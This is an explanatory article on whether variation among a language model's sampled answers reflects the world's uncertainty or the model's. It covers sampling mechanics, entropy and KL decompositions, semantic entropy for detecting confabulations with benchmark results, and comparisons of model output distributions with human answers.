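# Does variation between a language model's sampled answers measure the world's uncertainty or the model's?

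## How repeated sampling works and what its variation could measure

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is, using patterns from a very large body of writing. Most systems then pick the continuation partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run. These differences are called sampling variation. Some people treat wide variation as a warning that the model may be wrong, and have the system abstain or ask for clarification. Others run a model many times to imitate survey respondents, and want the variation in its answers to match the variation among real people's.

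Suppose a model answers two questions a hundred times each, and its answers to both split evenly. The first question is whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. The second, from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Although the two sets of answers look the same, an even split suits only the coin, where no further reading would improve on it. On the Swahili question it is a failure, because the word means head and any dictionary would settle the matter.

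### From scores to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out the standard procedure. The network reads the prompt and computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities:

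P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only two possible tokens, scores of 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and equal scores would give 0.5 each. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the network again, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

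All the randomness comes from the draw, when the program picks each token according to the network's probabilities. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the network computes the same probabilities every time it reads the same text. A program that always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, therefore shows no variation. With greedy decoding, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.51 and tails 0.49 would answer "heads" every time. Other settings, especially temperature, sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw, which changes the variation but not what the model has learned.

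### From text to an answer distribution

Responses can differ in wording and still give the same answer, as in Liang and colleagues' example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". A common way to match such responses is to test whether each implies the other, and count them as one answer if they do. Other methods ask a language model to judge whether the responses match, or compare numerical representations of them.

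Suppose ten runs of the coin question produce "Heads" four times, "It landed on heads" twice, "Tails" three times and "The coin came up tails" once. Anyone counting strings finds four different responses. Anyone counting meanings finds two answers, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Those shares are an estimate of the answer distribution, written p. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give the exact quantity behind the estimate:

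p(a) = Σ P(y), summed over every response y that states answer a

Some responses state no valid answer, and Arabi and colleagues put those in a separate category. Other responses are harder to sort by rule. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) ask which category a string like "probably heads" belongs in, and note that a longer response may describe several events at once.

The share of samples that give a particular answer also has sampling error. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 7–3 or more unevenly about one time in three, and so do ten samples from a model that gives the answer with probability p = 0.5. The standard error of the share is √(p(1−p)/n) for n samples. At p = 0.5, this is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred.

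### Two kinds of uncertainty

The usual terms for the difference between the coin and the Swahili word come from statistics and engineering. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread that remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty is due to what the model has not learned, so more data or a better model could reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge.

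A single question can involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes someone who has flipped an unfamiliar coin a few times and does not know whether it is fair. A thousand flips would largely settle that question, but the next flip would still be just as random.

A single probability does not show how much of each kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare an observer who is certain that a coin is fair with one who knows nothing about it and regards every possible bias as equally likely. The first observer gives heads a probability of 1/2. The second averages over all biases α from 0 to 1 and also gets 1/2, since ∫α dα = 1/2. But after ten heads in a row, the first observer still gives heads a probability of 1/2, while the second, using Bayes' rule, gives it 11/12.

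The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what an observer knows. A coin in flight obeys Newtonian mechanics. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way. For someone who could measure the throw precisely enough, uncertainty about the result would be a gap in knowledge that measurement could fill.

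Much cruder information also changes the probability of heads. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coin landed on the side that had started face up 50.8% of the time. This same-side rate ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% across people. So the best probability for heads is 0.500 for someone who knows only that a person will toss a coin, 0.508 for someone who also sees it start heads up, and perhaps slightly different for someone who also knows the tosser's record.

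Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have meaning only relative to a setting: the information in the inputs, the possible outputs, the models available to the learner and the process that generates the data. In their illustration, two classes of object overlap when a learner sees one feature of each object, and some errors look unavoidable. Adding a second feature separates the classes, and the apparent noise disappears. But the fitting problem becomes harder and the learner needs more data, so its epistemic uncertainty rises. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a die roll, which is aleatoric only for models that do not track the die's microscopic state.

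A question can have many possible answers because the prompt leaves out details, as "Who won the final?" does until the user adds the sport and the year. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) uses "aleatoric" only for questions where no such clarification would help. Its example is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and several other answers are all plausible.

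"Reducible" needs a similar qualification, because whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data the learner can get. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden two-valued fact leaves uncertainty that no amount of data from the model's normal conditions of use can reduce, but that one observation of a different kind removes entirely. The Swahili question is much like this, since one line of a Swahili dictionary would settle it but a million more English sentences about coins would not.

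### What counts as the world's distribution

To judge whether a model's spread of answers is right, a researcher needs a reference distribution, written p*, to compare it with. Writers who refer to the world's uncertainty may mean physical chances, the answers a human population would give, or how often statements occur in text. These distributions can differ greatly.

A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but people who imagine tosses favour heads. *Heads or tails?* reanalysed several data sets and found that about 80% of respondents began an imagined sequence with heads. The share who choose heads also depends on how the experimenter asks. The New Republic's *Psychologists know how to predict coin tosses* describes a follow-up with 248 participants, in which 87% chose heads after the instruction "enter H for Heads" and 69% chose tails after "enter T for Tails".

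Text contains very few recorded sequences of coin flips. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports a search of 500,000 documents from Wikipedia and 500,000 from C4, a collection of web text, that found no qualifying sequence of ten or more flips. A statistics forum yielded 13 genuine examples, totaling 161 flips. Most strings of the letters H and T in such collections come from computer code.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found a bias towards heads in every model tested. Base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not had the post-training that makes an assistant, gave roughly 70% heads, even when the prompt described a coin with some other bias. That rate is closer to the one for tosses people imagine than to the one for real tosses, though it matches neither. The figure alone does not establish what causes the bias.

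In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found the phrase "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection, although most people agree that bananas are typically yellow. Writers tend to leave out what readers will assume, a habit known as reporting bias. A model that reproduced the Google Books counts perfectly would choose green over yellow about four times in five, which is badly wrong by most people's judgement. Paik and colleagues also had crowd workers rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours. The colour predictions of the language models they tested, including GPT-2, correlated more strongly with the text than with these ratings.

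Public opinion can differ from fact in the same way. Wagner and Abend use survey figures in which roughly 80% of American adults say Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model whose answers matched those figures would tell about one user in ten, with full confidence, that Earth is flat.

The right amount of variation also depends on what the prompt asks for. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the prompt asks for reports of past tosses, 60% of the answers should be heads. If it asks for a guess about an unseen toss, the best strategy is to answer heads every time, which is right 60% of the time, while mixing heads and tails 60–40 is right only 52% of the time. A model that gives the same guess a hundred times may therefore be making the best guess, and its unanimity would not show whether the coin is random.

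### Entropy, divergence and the gap between p and p*

The standard measure of spread is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer, and largest when all answers are equally common. With natural logarithms, an even split between two answers has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Semantic entropy is computed over groups of answers that share a meaning, rather than over strings of text.

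For the gap between a model's answers and a reference distribution, many researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(a) ln [p*(a) / p(a)]

This is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A third quantity, cross-entropy, is −Σ p*(a) ln p(a). It gives the average surprise of someone who expects answers in the proportions p when they in fact arrive in the proportions p*. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL sum splits into cross-entropy minus H(p*). Rearranged, that gives

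cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

Tomov and colleagues call the left side total uncertainty, the entropy of the reference distribution aleatoric uncertainty, and the KL divergence epistemic uncertainty.

One of their own questions serves to work it through: "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" They estimate p* from Wikipedia, by counting passages that support each answer, and find 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. That makes p* 0.67 and 0.33. Suppose a model answers Elsa in 90 runs out of 100. Then

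- H(p*) = −0.67 ln 0.67 − 0.33 ln 0.33 ≈ 0.63
- KL(p* ‖ p) = 0.67 ln(0.67/0.90) + 0.33 ln(0.33/0.10) ≈ 0.19
- cross-entropy = −0.67 ln 0.90 − 0.33 ln 0.10 ≈ 0.82

The two questions from the beginning sit at the extremes of the same identity.

| Question | Reference p* | Model's p | H(p*) | KL(p* ‖ p) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess in *Frozen* | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
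| Fair coin | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Meaning of *kichwa* | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Repeated sampling alone gives only p, the distribution of the model's answers, and therefore only its entropy H(p), which does not appear in the identity. In the *Frozen* example, H(p) is 0.33, about half the entropy of the reference distribution, so the model's answers vary too little. Nobody could tell this from the samples without the Wikipedia counts.

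Small samples can also make the KL divergence infinite. This happens if all twenty runs produce Elsa, because the estimate of p for Anna is then zero. Arabi and colleagues measure error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions and stays between 0 and 1.

"Epistemic" is also an imprecise name for the KL term, which includes failures to sample correctly as well as missing knowledge. Tomov and colleagues assume that the model could in principle represent p*, so that better training could close any gap. But a model can have the facts it needs and still sample incorrectly. Arabi and colleagues gave a small post-trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the reference distribution in the prompt, saying that a coin had a 0.005 probability of heads, and the model put 0.678 on heads. For five of the six families of distribution they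 tested, the model could also correctly name the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but its samples still didn't match the distribution.

Researchers also disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty means distance from p*. *Position* (2025), a critique of the vocabulary as applied to language-model agents, contrasts a definition based on how much plausible models' predictions differ with one based on how many plausible models remain.

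### Three views of the variation

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) noted in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers interpret the same model probabilities in two ways, often without saying which. Researchers who use repeated sampling also differ in this way. On one view, variation shows what the model does not know, so it is likely to be wrong on questions where its answers are scattered. The test of this view is calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. On the other view, variation reproduces how people's answers differ, so the test is whether the model gives each answer to a question as often as a human population does. Tomov and colleagues argue that a single answer distribution cannot separate the model's uncertainty from the world's, because the same distribution could match the true one perfectly or be far from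 it.

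## The view that variation shows what the model does not know

Proponents of this view argue that a model will repeat a fact it knows but give different answers from run to run when it is guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each from Llama 2 Chat 70B, a post-trained model from Meta. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model named Portugal in every sample. When asked for the function of a protein called STARD10, it described a regulator of the mTOR pathway in one response, a protein that affects the cell's internal skeleton in another, and a regulator of meiosis in a third. A fourth response mentioned lipid metabolism, which is close to the reference answer, a lipid transfer protein.

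Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with something irrelevant, such as the random seed, which sets a program's random draws. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on the next.

A model that lacks a fact could in principle decline to answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links models' failure to decline with training that rewards fluent answers over abstention, and interprets incompatible answers as "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". Sampling can also explain the variation without referring to belief. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1. Nearly all the probability goes to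 one continuation when the training text often pairs fado with Portugal. But if the text hardly mentions STARD10, many continuations that sound like protein functions each get a small share, and random draws will often pick different ones.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model repeats consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from its training data, so they do not claim that agreement between samples always shows knowledge. They also do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* states the practical rule more broadly. It recommends the method as a safety gate in medical work, on the grounds that an answer is more likely to be wrong when samples disagree and more trustworthy when they agree.

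### How to compute semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to keep differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy over these strings is 0.94. Counting the two Paris answers as one, with probability 0.9, lowers the entropy to 0.33.

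Farquhar and colleagues compute the entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, with rules that discard the least likely tokens. To judge accuracy, they draw one more answer at temperature 0.1, a setting that nearly always picks the most probable tokens, and mark that answer right or wrong.

The next step is to test whether two answers imply each other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. When they checked 300 of its judgements by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to make the same judgement.

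The program then groups the answers by comparing each one in turn with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if it and that first member imply each other, and starts a new group if there is no such group.

Requiring two answers to imply each other can separate answers that do not conflict. Llama 2 Chat 70B dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups and flagged a probable confabulation. Whether that was a mistake depends on how exact an answer the user needed.

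The last step is to add up the probabilities of the responses in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and compute their entropy. For the many commercial models whose probabilities are not available, Farquhar and colleagues instead use the share of samples in each group. They found that this "discrete" version worked about as well.

Suppose that ten answers about sotorasib fall into three groups: seven samples say KRAS G12C, two say KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. The discrete semantic entropy is

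H = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0 nats, and ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A system that abstains above 0.5 nats would not answer here, although the most common answer is correct.

Published entropy values are not always comparable, because the formula has changed. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging −ln p over the groups, giving each group equal weight regardless of how many samples it holds. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as in the calculation above. For the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first formula gives 1.42 and the second gives 0.80.

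The method can also miss plausible meanings when it draws only a few samples, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out. An answer with a true probability of 0.1 is absent from ten samples about 35% of the time, and from five samples about 59% of the time.

### Agreement between samples as a confidence score

Semantic entropy is a score for the whole question, so in the sotorasib example it is 0.80 whichever answer the system shows the user. The simplest score for confidence in a particular answer is the share of samples that give it, which is 0.7 for KRAS G12C, 0.2 for KRAS G12D and 0.1 for the other protein.

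*From Tokens to Semantics* also notes that strict grouping throws away partial similarity. Several methods therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a similarity between 0 and 1. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, set out the formulas for a widely used family of such scores. With m samples, and s(i, j) for the similarity of answers i and j,

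confidence in answer j = (1/m) Σᵢ s(i, j)

Deg = 1 − (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

Deg, short for degree matrix, is an uncertainty score for the whole question. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the confidence formula gives back the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The double sum is 7² + 2² + 1² = 54, so Deg is 1 − 54/100 = 0.46. This is the probability that two answers picked at random from the ten, with replacement, fall in different groups. A related score, EigV, is computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities. With the same 0-or-1 similarity, it equals the number of groups, which is 3 here. With graded similarity it can be fractional, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" might count as one and a half meanings instead of two.

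### How well these scores predict errors

Kuhn and colleagues ran their tests on OPT, a family of base models from Meta. They took about 8,000 questions from each of two data sets. TriviaQA has trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, and CoQA has questions about a passage that the model can read. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, correctly answered 50.6% of the questions from TriviaQA and 82.3% of those from CoQA.

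The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. These results depended on temperature, and an intermediate setting worked best.

The model's answers varied more in meaning when it was wrong, which fits the idea that guessing produces variation. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Counting meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, not far behind entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

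Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to five data sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google queries and simple arithmetic. They withheld the supporting passages because models that could read them made too few errors to study. Across 30 combinations of data set and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Two methods that do not rely on disagreement also scored lower than semantic entropy. Asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state averaged 0.687.

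They infer from this that confabulations are a principal type of error, since a method suited only to arbitrary errors outperformed methods that could also have detected consistent ones. But consistent errors could be common and still produce the same ranking if the other methods were poor at detecting them.

The same paper applies the method to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-documented people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. Resampling whole sentences would not have worked, because one run might describe a person's family and the next their career. The entropy scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly did.

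Newer benchmarks put semantic entropy in the middle of a crowded field. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They drew five samples at temperature 1, had the models reason step by step before answering, and used GPT-5.1 to judge correctness. Besides TriviaQA and CoQA they used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The AUROC of semantic entropy varied with both the model and the data set:

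| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The average is 0.76, so the score puts a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order about one time in four. On TriviaQA it does worse for the two stronger models, which answer nearly 90% of the questions correctly. Perhaps these models more often repeat their errors from sample to sample, but the pattern does not hold on HotpotQA, where DeepSeek-V3.2 has the best result of all. All four models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

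Other ways of measuring agreement do slightly better. The best in Wang and Zhang's comparison was SelfCheckGPT, which checks how well the samples support the answer the system gives. It averaged 0.783, and Deg averaged 0.782. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, and also found Deg and EigV the best overall, though the results depended on the task. Kang and colleagues found that the performance of semantic entropy depended on the task too. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.813 on TriviaQA, 0.735 on school mathematics problems and 0.681 on biographies.

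Wang and Zhang also found that combining repeated sampling with a model's own probability estimates predicted errors better than measuring disagreement between samples alone. They asked models to write down several candidate answers with a probability for each. One such response predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy did from five samples, with an average AUROC of 0.771. Averaging the written probabilities over five responses raised this to 0.825.

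### Why the method works when there is one right answer

Tomov and colleagues give a mathematical reason for these successes. It applies to questions with exactly one right answer, where the reference distribution p\* puts all its probability on that answer and has zero entropy. The gap between p\* and the model's answer distribution p then takes a simple form:

KL(p\* ‖ p) = −ln p(right answer)

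If the model gives the right answer in 70% of samples, the gap is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. At 20% it is 1.61, and at 10% it is 2.30. In the sotorasib example, the entropy is 0.80 in all three cases. The cases differ only in which of the three groups contains the right answer, and nobody can tell that from the samples.

High entropy nevertheless guarantees a gap of some size. When answers are widely scattered, no single answer can hold much probability, and that includes the right one. To make this exact, suppose there are K possible answers and the most probable has probability α. Entropy is greatest when the others share the remainder equally, which gives

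H_max(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(K − 1)]

If the entropy is at least δ, the top probability can be no larger than the value of α at which H_max(α) = δ. Tomov and colleagues call that value α_δ. The right answer cannot have more probability than the top answer, so their Theorem 3.1 follows:

KL(p\* ‖ p) ≥ −ln α_δ

If there are two possible answers and the entropy is 0.5 nats, α_δ is about 0.8, because a split of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats and a more lopsided split would have less. The gap is therefore at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats.

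The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten possible answers, the entropy can be 0.5 nats even when the top answer has a probability of about 0.91, because the remaining 0.09 can be spread evenly over the other nine. The minimum gap is then only 0.09 nats.

The most common answer can also be correct even when the theorem guarantees a gap. At the minimum gap of 0.22 nats in the two-answer case, the model gives the right answer in 80% of samples, so a system that reports the most common answer would be correct. The theorem limits only how good the whole answer distribution can be.

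Low entropy is harder to interpret, because a model can put most of its probability on a wrong answer. If the entropy is at most 0.5 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.8. If that answer is right, the gap is at most 0.22 nats. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.2, so the gap is at least −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. These two cases cannot be told apart from the entropy alone.

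What Theorem 3.2 adds is a limit on how often the bad case can occur. Write γ for the smallest top probability that an entropy of δ or less allows (0.8 in this example), and L̄ for the model's average gap over all questions. Then, for δ up to ln 2,

Pr(gap ≤ −ln γ, given H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L̄ / [−ln(1 − γ) · Pr(H(p) ≤ δ)]

Every confidently wrong answer adds at least 1.61 nats to the total gap, so a model with a small average gap cannot have many of them. If the average gap is 0.2 nats and the model has low entropy on 80% of questions, at least 84% of its low-entropy answers have a small gap, because 1 − 0.2/(1.61 × 0.8) ≈ 0.84. If the average gap is 1 nat, the guaranteed share falls to 22%, and above about 1.29 nats there is no guarantee.

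So agreement between samples is reassuring only if the model is already accurate, on average, on the kind of question being asked. A low average gap on trivia does not guarantee a low average gap on harder questions. Someone who does not know the model's accuracy on those harder questions cannot use the theorem, however closely the samples agree.

Tomov and colleagues checked the relationship on TriviaQA with six models, drawing 30 samples per question. For pairs of questions, they measured how often the one with the higher entropy also had the larger gap, a statistic that works like AUROC. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91. The mathematics guarantees part of this result, since the entropy and the gap come from the same answer distribution and no data could violate the lower bound. However, these models seldom combined low entropy with a large gap, which is informative because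 the mathematics allows that combination.

### Which questions have one right answer

The whole argument assumes that p\* has a single answer. Without that assumption, the gap is no longer −ln p(right answer) and neither theorem applies. When Tomov and colleagues tested questions with several right answers, semantic entropy ranked the gaps only slightly better than chance.

The experiments also assume that every question has one right answer. Kang and colleagues argue that scoring a method by whether answers are correct inherently tests how well it measures epistemic uncertainty. That holds under this assumption, because answers with different meanings can't all be correct. But the AUROC figures therefore come mostly from the conditions in which the theorems predict success, and they offer little evidence about other questions.

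Many real uses meet the condition, such as solving arithmetic problems, looking up a date of birth, or extracting an invoice number from a document. But the question has to be specific ("Who won the final?" is not), and the required level of detail has to be clear, or an answer that gives a year and one that gives the full date may count as disagreeing.

Translation and summarisation usually fail the condition because many different outputs are acceptable. Programming tasks also fail it if the grouping step treats two correct programs as different answers. Prompts that ask a model to play a survey respondent, or to name one princess from *Frozen*, fail it because they are designed to allow more than one answer.

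Tomov and colleagues contrast two medical questions. One is about drugs for type 2 diabetes, and varied answers to it may reflect the real range of options. The other is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. The only right answer is insulin, so a model that gives several different answers is making mistakes. A clinic that used semantic entropy to screen a model's answers for safety would need to know which kind of question it was asking before it could interpret the score.

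## The view that variation reproduces how people's answers differ

Proponents of this view expect a model's answers to vary because people's answers do. Some writers follow "After a cup of" with "coffee" and others with "tea", so a model trained on their writing should produce both words, about as often as they do. The reference distribution p\* is then a distribution over people, or over the text they wrote. A wide spread of answers can match p\* exactly, and a model that always produced "coffee" would match it poorly.

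### Why training on text should copy its variation

During training, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. The loss at each step is −ln of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

Suppose "After a cup of" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by "coffee" 50 times and "tea" 50 times. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If it gives "coffee" 0.9 and "tea" 0.1, its loss is 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, for an average of 1.20. If it gives "coffee" all the probability, its loss is infinite whenever "tea" appears.

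The same reasoning works for any split. The average loss is the cross-entropy between the text's frequencies, p\*, and the model's probabilities, p, which equals H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p). Training can reduce only the KL term, so the loss is lowest when p equals p\*. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this as a proposition, but warns that real training will not reach the optimum, because data are limited, optimisation is imperfect and a network cannot represent every distribution.

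For any context in the training text, the probabilities with the lowest loss are simple ratios:

P(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

If a model gave each next token a probability equal to how often writers choose it after the same text, it would also produce each whole answer as often as writers do, as long as the program samples at temperature 1 and discards no tokens.

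### Most contexts occur only once

But long contexts seldom recur. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of base models whose training text is public. These models read up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Even a 20-token string is unlikely to occur twice in the training text unless it is part of a longer duplicated passage, and only about 1% of the models' training contexts are shorter than 20 tokens.

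If a context occurs once, the formula gives a probability of 1 to whatever followed it. A model that reached the lowest possible loss on its training text would have memorised that text, and would hardly vary when continuing most of it. The argument therefore depends on treating the text as a sample of what writers might have written. The model has to estimate what else they might have written by generalising from similar contexts, such as many other sentences about hot drinks.

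Models generalise in this way. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur only once in Pythia's training text, yet the largest model's next-token distribution after them had an entropy of 6.15 nats, the same as if the probability were spread evenly over about 470 tokens. We can't tell from a single occurrence whether writers' continuations would vary in a similar way.

When a context occurs often, the model's probabilities can be compared directly with the text's. Izzo sampled such contexts, balanced across lengths and frequencies, and found that the total variation distance was at most 0.0056 for 20% of them. The closest matches were mostly templates and computer code with a single continuation, so they provide little evidence about variation.

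Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the fit tended to be worse where the continuations varied more. The rank correlation between this variation and the model's distance from the text was 0.81 for the largest model. One context with varied continuations, a line of code ending in "private String", occurred 14,151 times. The model's distance from the text was 0.79, and its probabilities were too spread out, with an entropy of 6.91 nats against 5.74 in the text. The fit was better for longer contexts and generally for larger models. Pythia's largest model has only 12 billion parameters, so today's leading models may come closer.

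### People asked for a word do not match the text

Even a model that reproduced the patterns in text perfectly would not necessarily match the answers people give when asked. In *Cloze but no cigar*, Smith and Levy (2011) took 300 four-word sentence openings that were common on the web and had 134 students continue each one, which psychologists call a cloze task. The log probabilities of the students' answers had a correlation of 0.52 with those from web text and 0.59 with those from books.

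| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key… | role | 94% | 42% |
| After a cup of… | coffee | 39.6% | 28% |
| After a cup of… | tea | 39.1% | 61% |
| In the winter and… | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and… | summer | 4.2% | 32% |

The students' answers were generally more spread out than the text frequencies, and they favoured familiar words and words associated with the opening. To find out whether the task alone caused these differences, Smith and Levy timed 38 other students as they read sentences word by word. The cloze answers helped to predict reading times even after accounting for text frequencies, but text frequencies did not significantly improve predictions based on the cloze answers. The answers therefore seem to differ from the text partly because readers' expectations do, although the result for books lost significance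 when the researchers added more controls.

The argument from training supports only the claim that the distribution of a model's samples matches that of text. A researcher who wants to use those samples in place of people's answers needs a further reason to think that the samples and the answers have the same distribution.

### Confidence and human variation in the same number

Suppose a program labels a comment offensive with a probability of 0.7. Baan and colleagues give two interpretations of this number and a test for each. To test it as confidence, a researcher collects predictions made with a probability of 0.7 across many comments and checks whether 70% of them are correct. To test it as human variation, the researcher asks many people to label the same comment and checks whether 70% choose "offensive".

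A program's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without matching how people's labels split on any comment. Suppose people split 90–10 on half the comments and 50–50 on the rest, and the program always gives a probability of 0.7 to the more common label, or to either label when they tie. If one randomly chosen person's label counts as correct, the program is right on 90% of the first half and 50% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 70%, which matches its confidence, but people did not split 70–30 on any comment.

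A program that describes people accurately can also look badly underconfident if the researcher counts the majority label as correct. When people split 60–40 and the program reproduces that split exactly, it gives the majority label a probability of 0.6, yet that label is counted as correct every time.

Common explanations of calibration leave this difference unclear. In one that Baan and colleagues cite, an event given a 70% probability should occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be that the program's prediction is correct or that a person chooses the label. Another refers to the true probabilities of correct class assignments without specifying whether people or the program assign the classes.

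Baan and colleagues argue that the distribution should represent human variation. Standard training produces a single function from inputs to probabilities, with no indication of how far to trust it. But a distribution over labels is a natural way to record that different people choose different labels. They would measure confidence separately, for example by using a second model to predict errors, comparing several models, or checking how far a new input lies from the training data.

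This argument is about the goal of training, and a distribution may still be useful for other purposes. For example, semantic entropy predicts errors on trivia questions, although nobody trained the models to signal doubt by varying their answers. Baan and colleagues also acknowledge that most data sets record only one label per input. A classifier trained on such data gets no examples of people disagreeing about the same item, just as a language model's training data seldom include two continuations of the same long context.

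### Tests on open text

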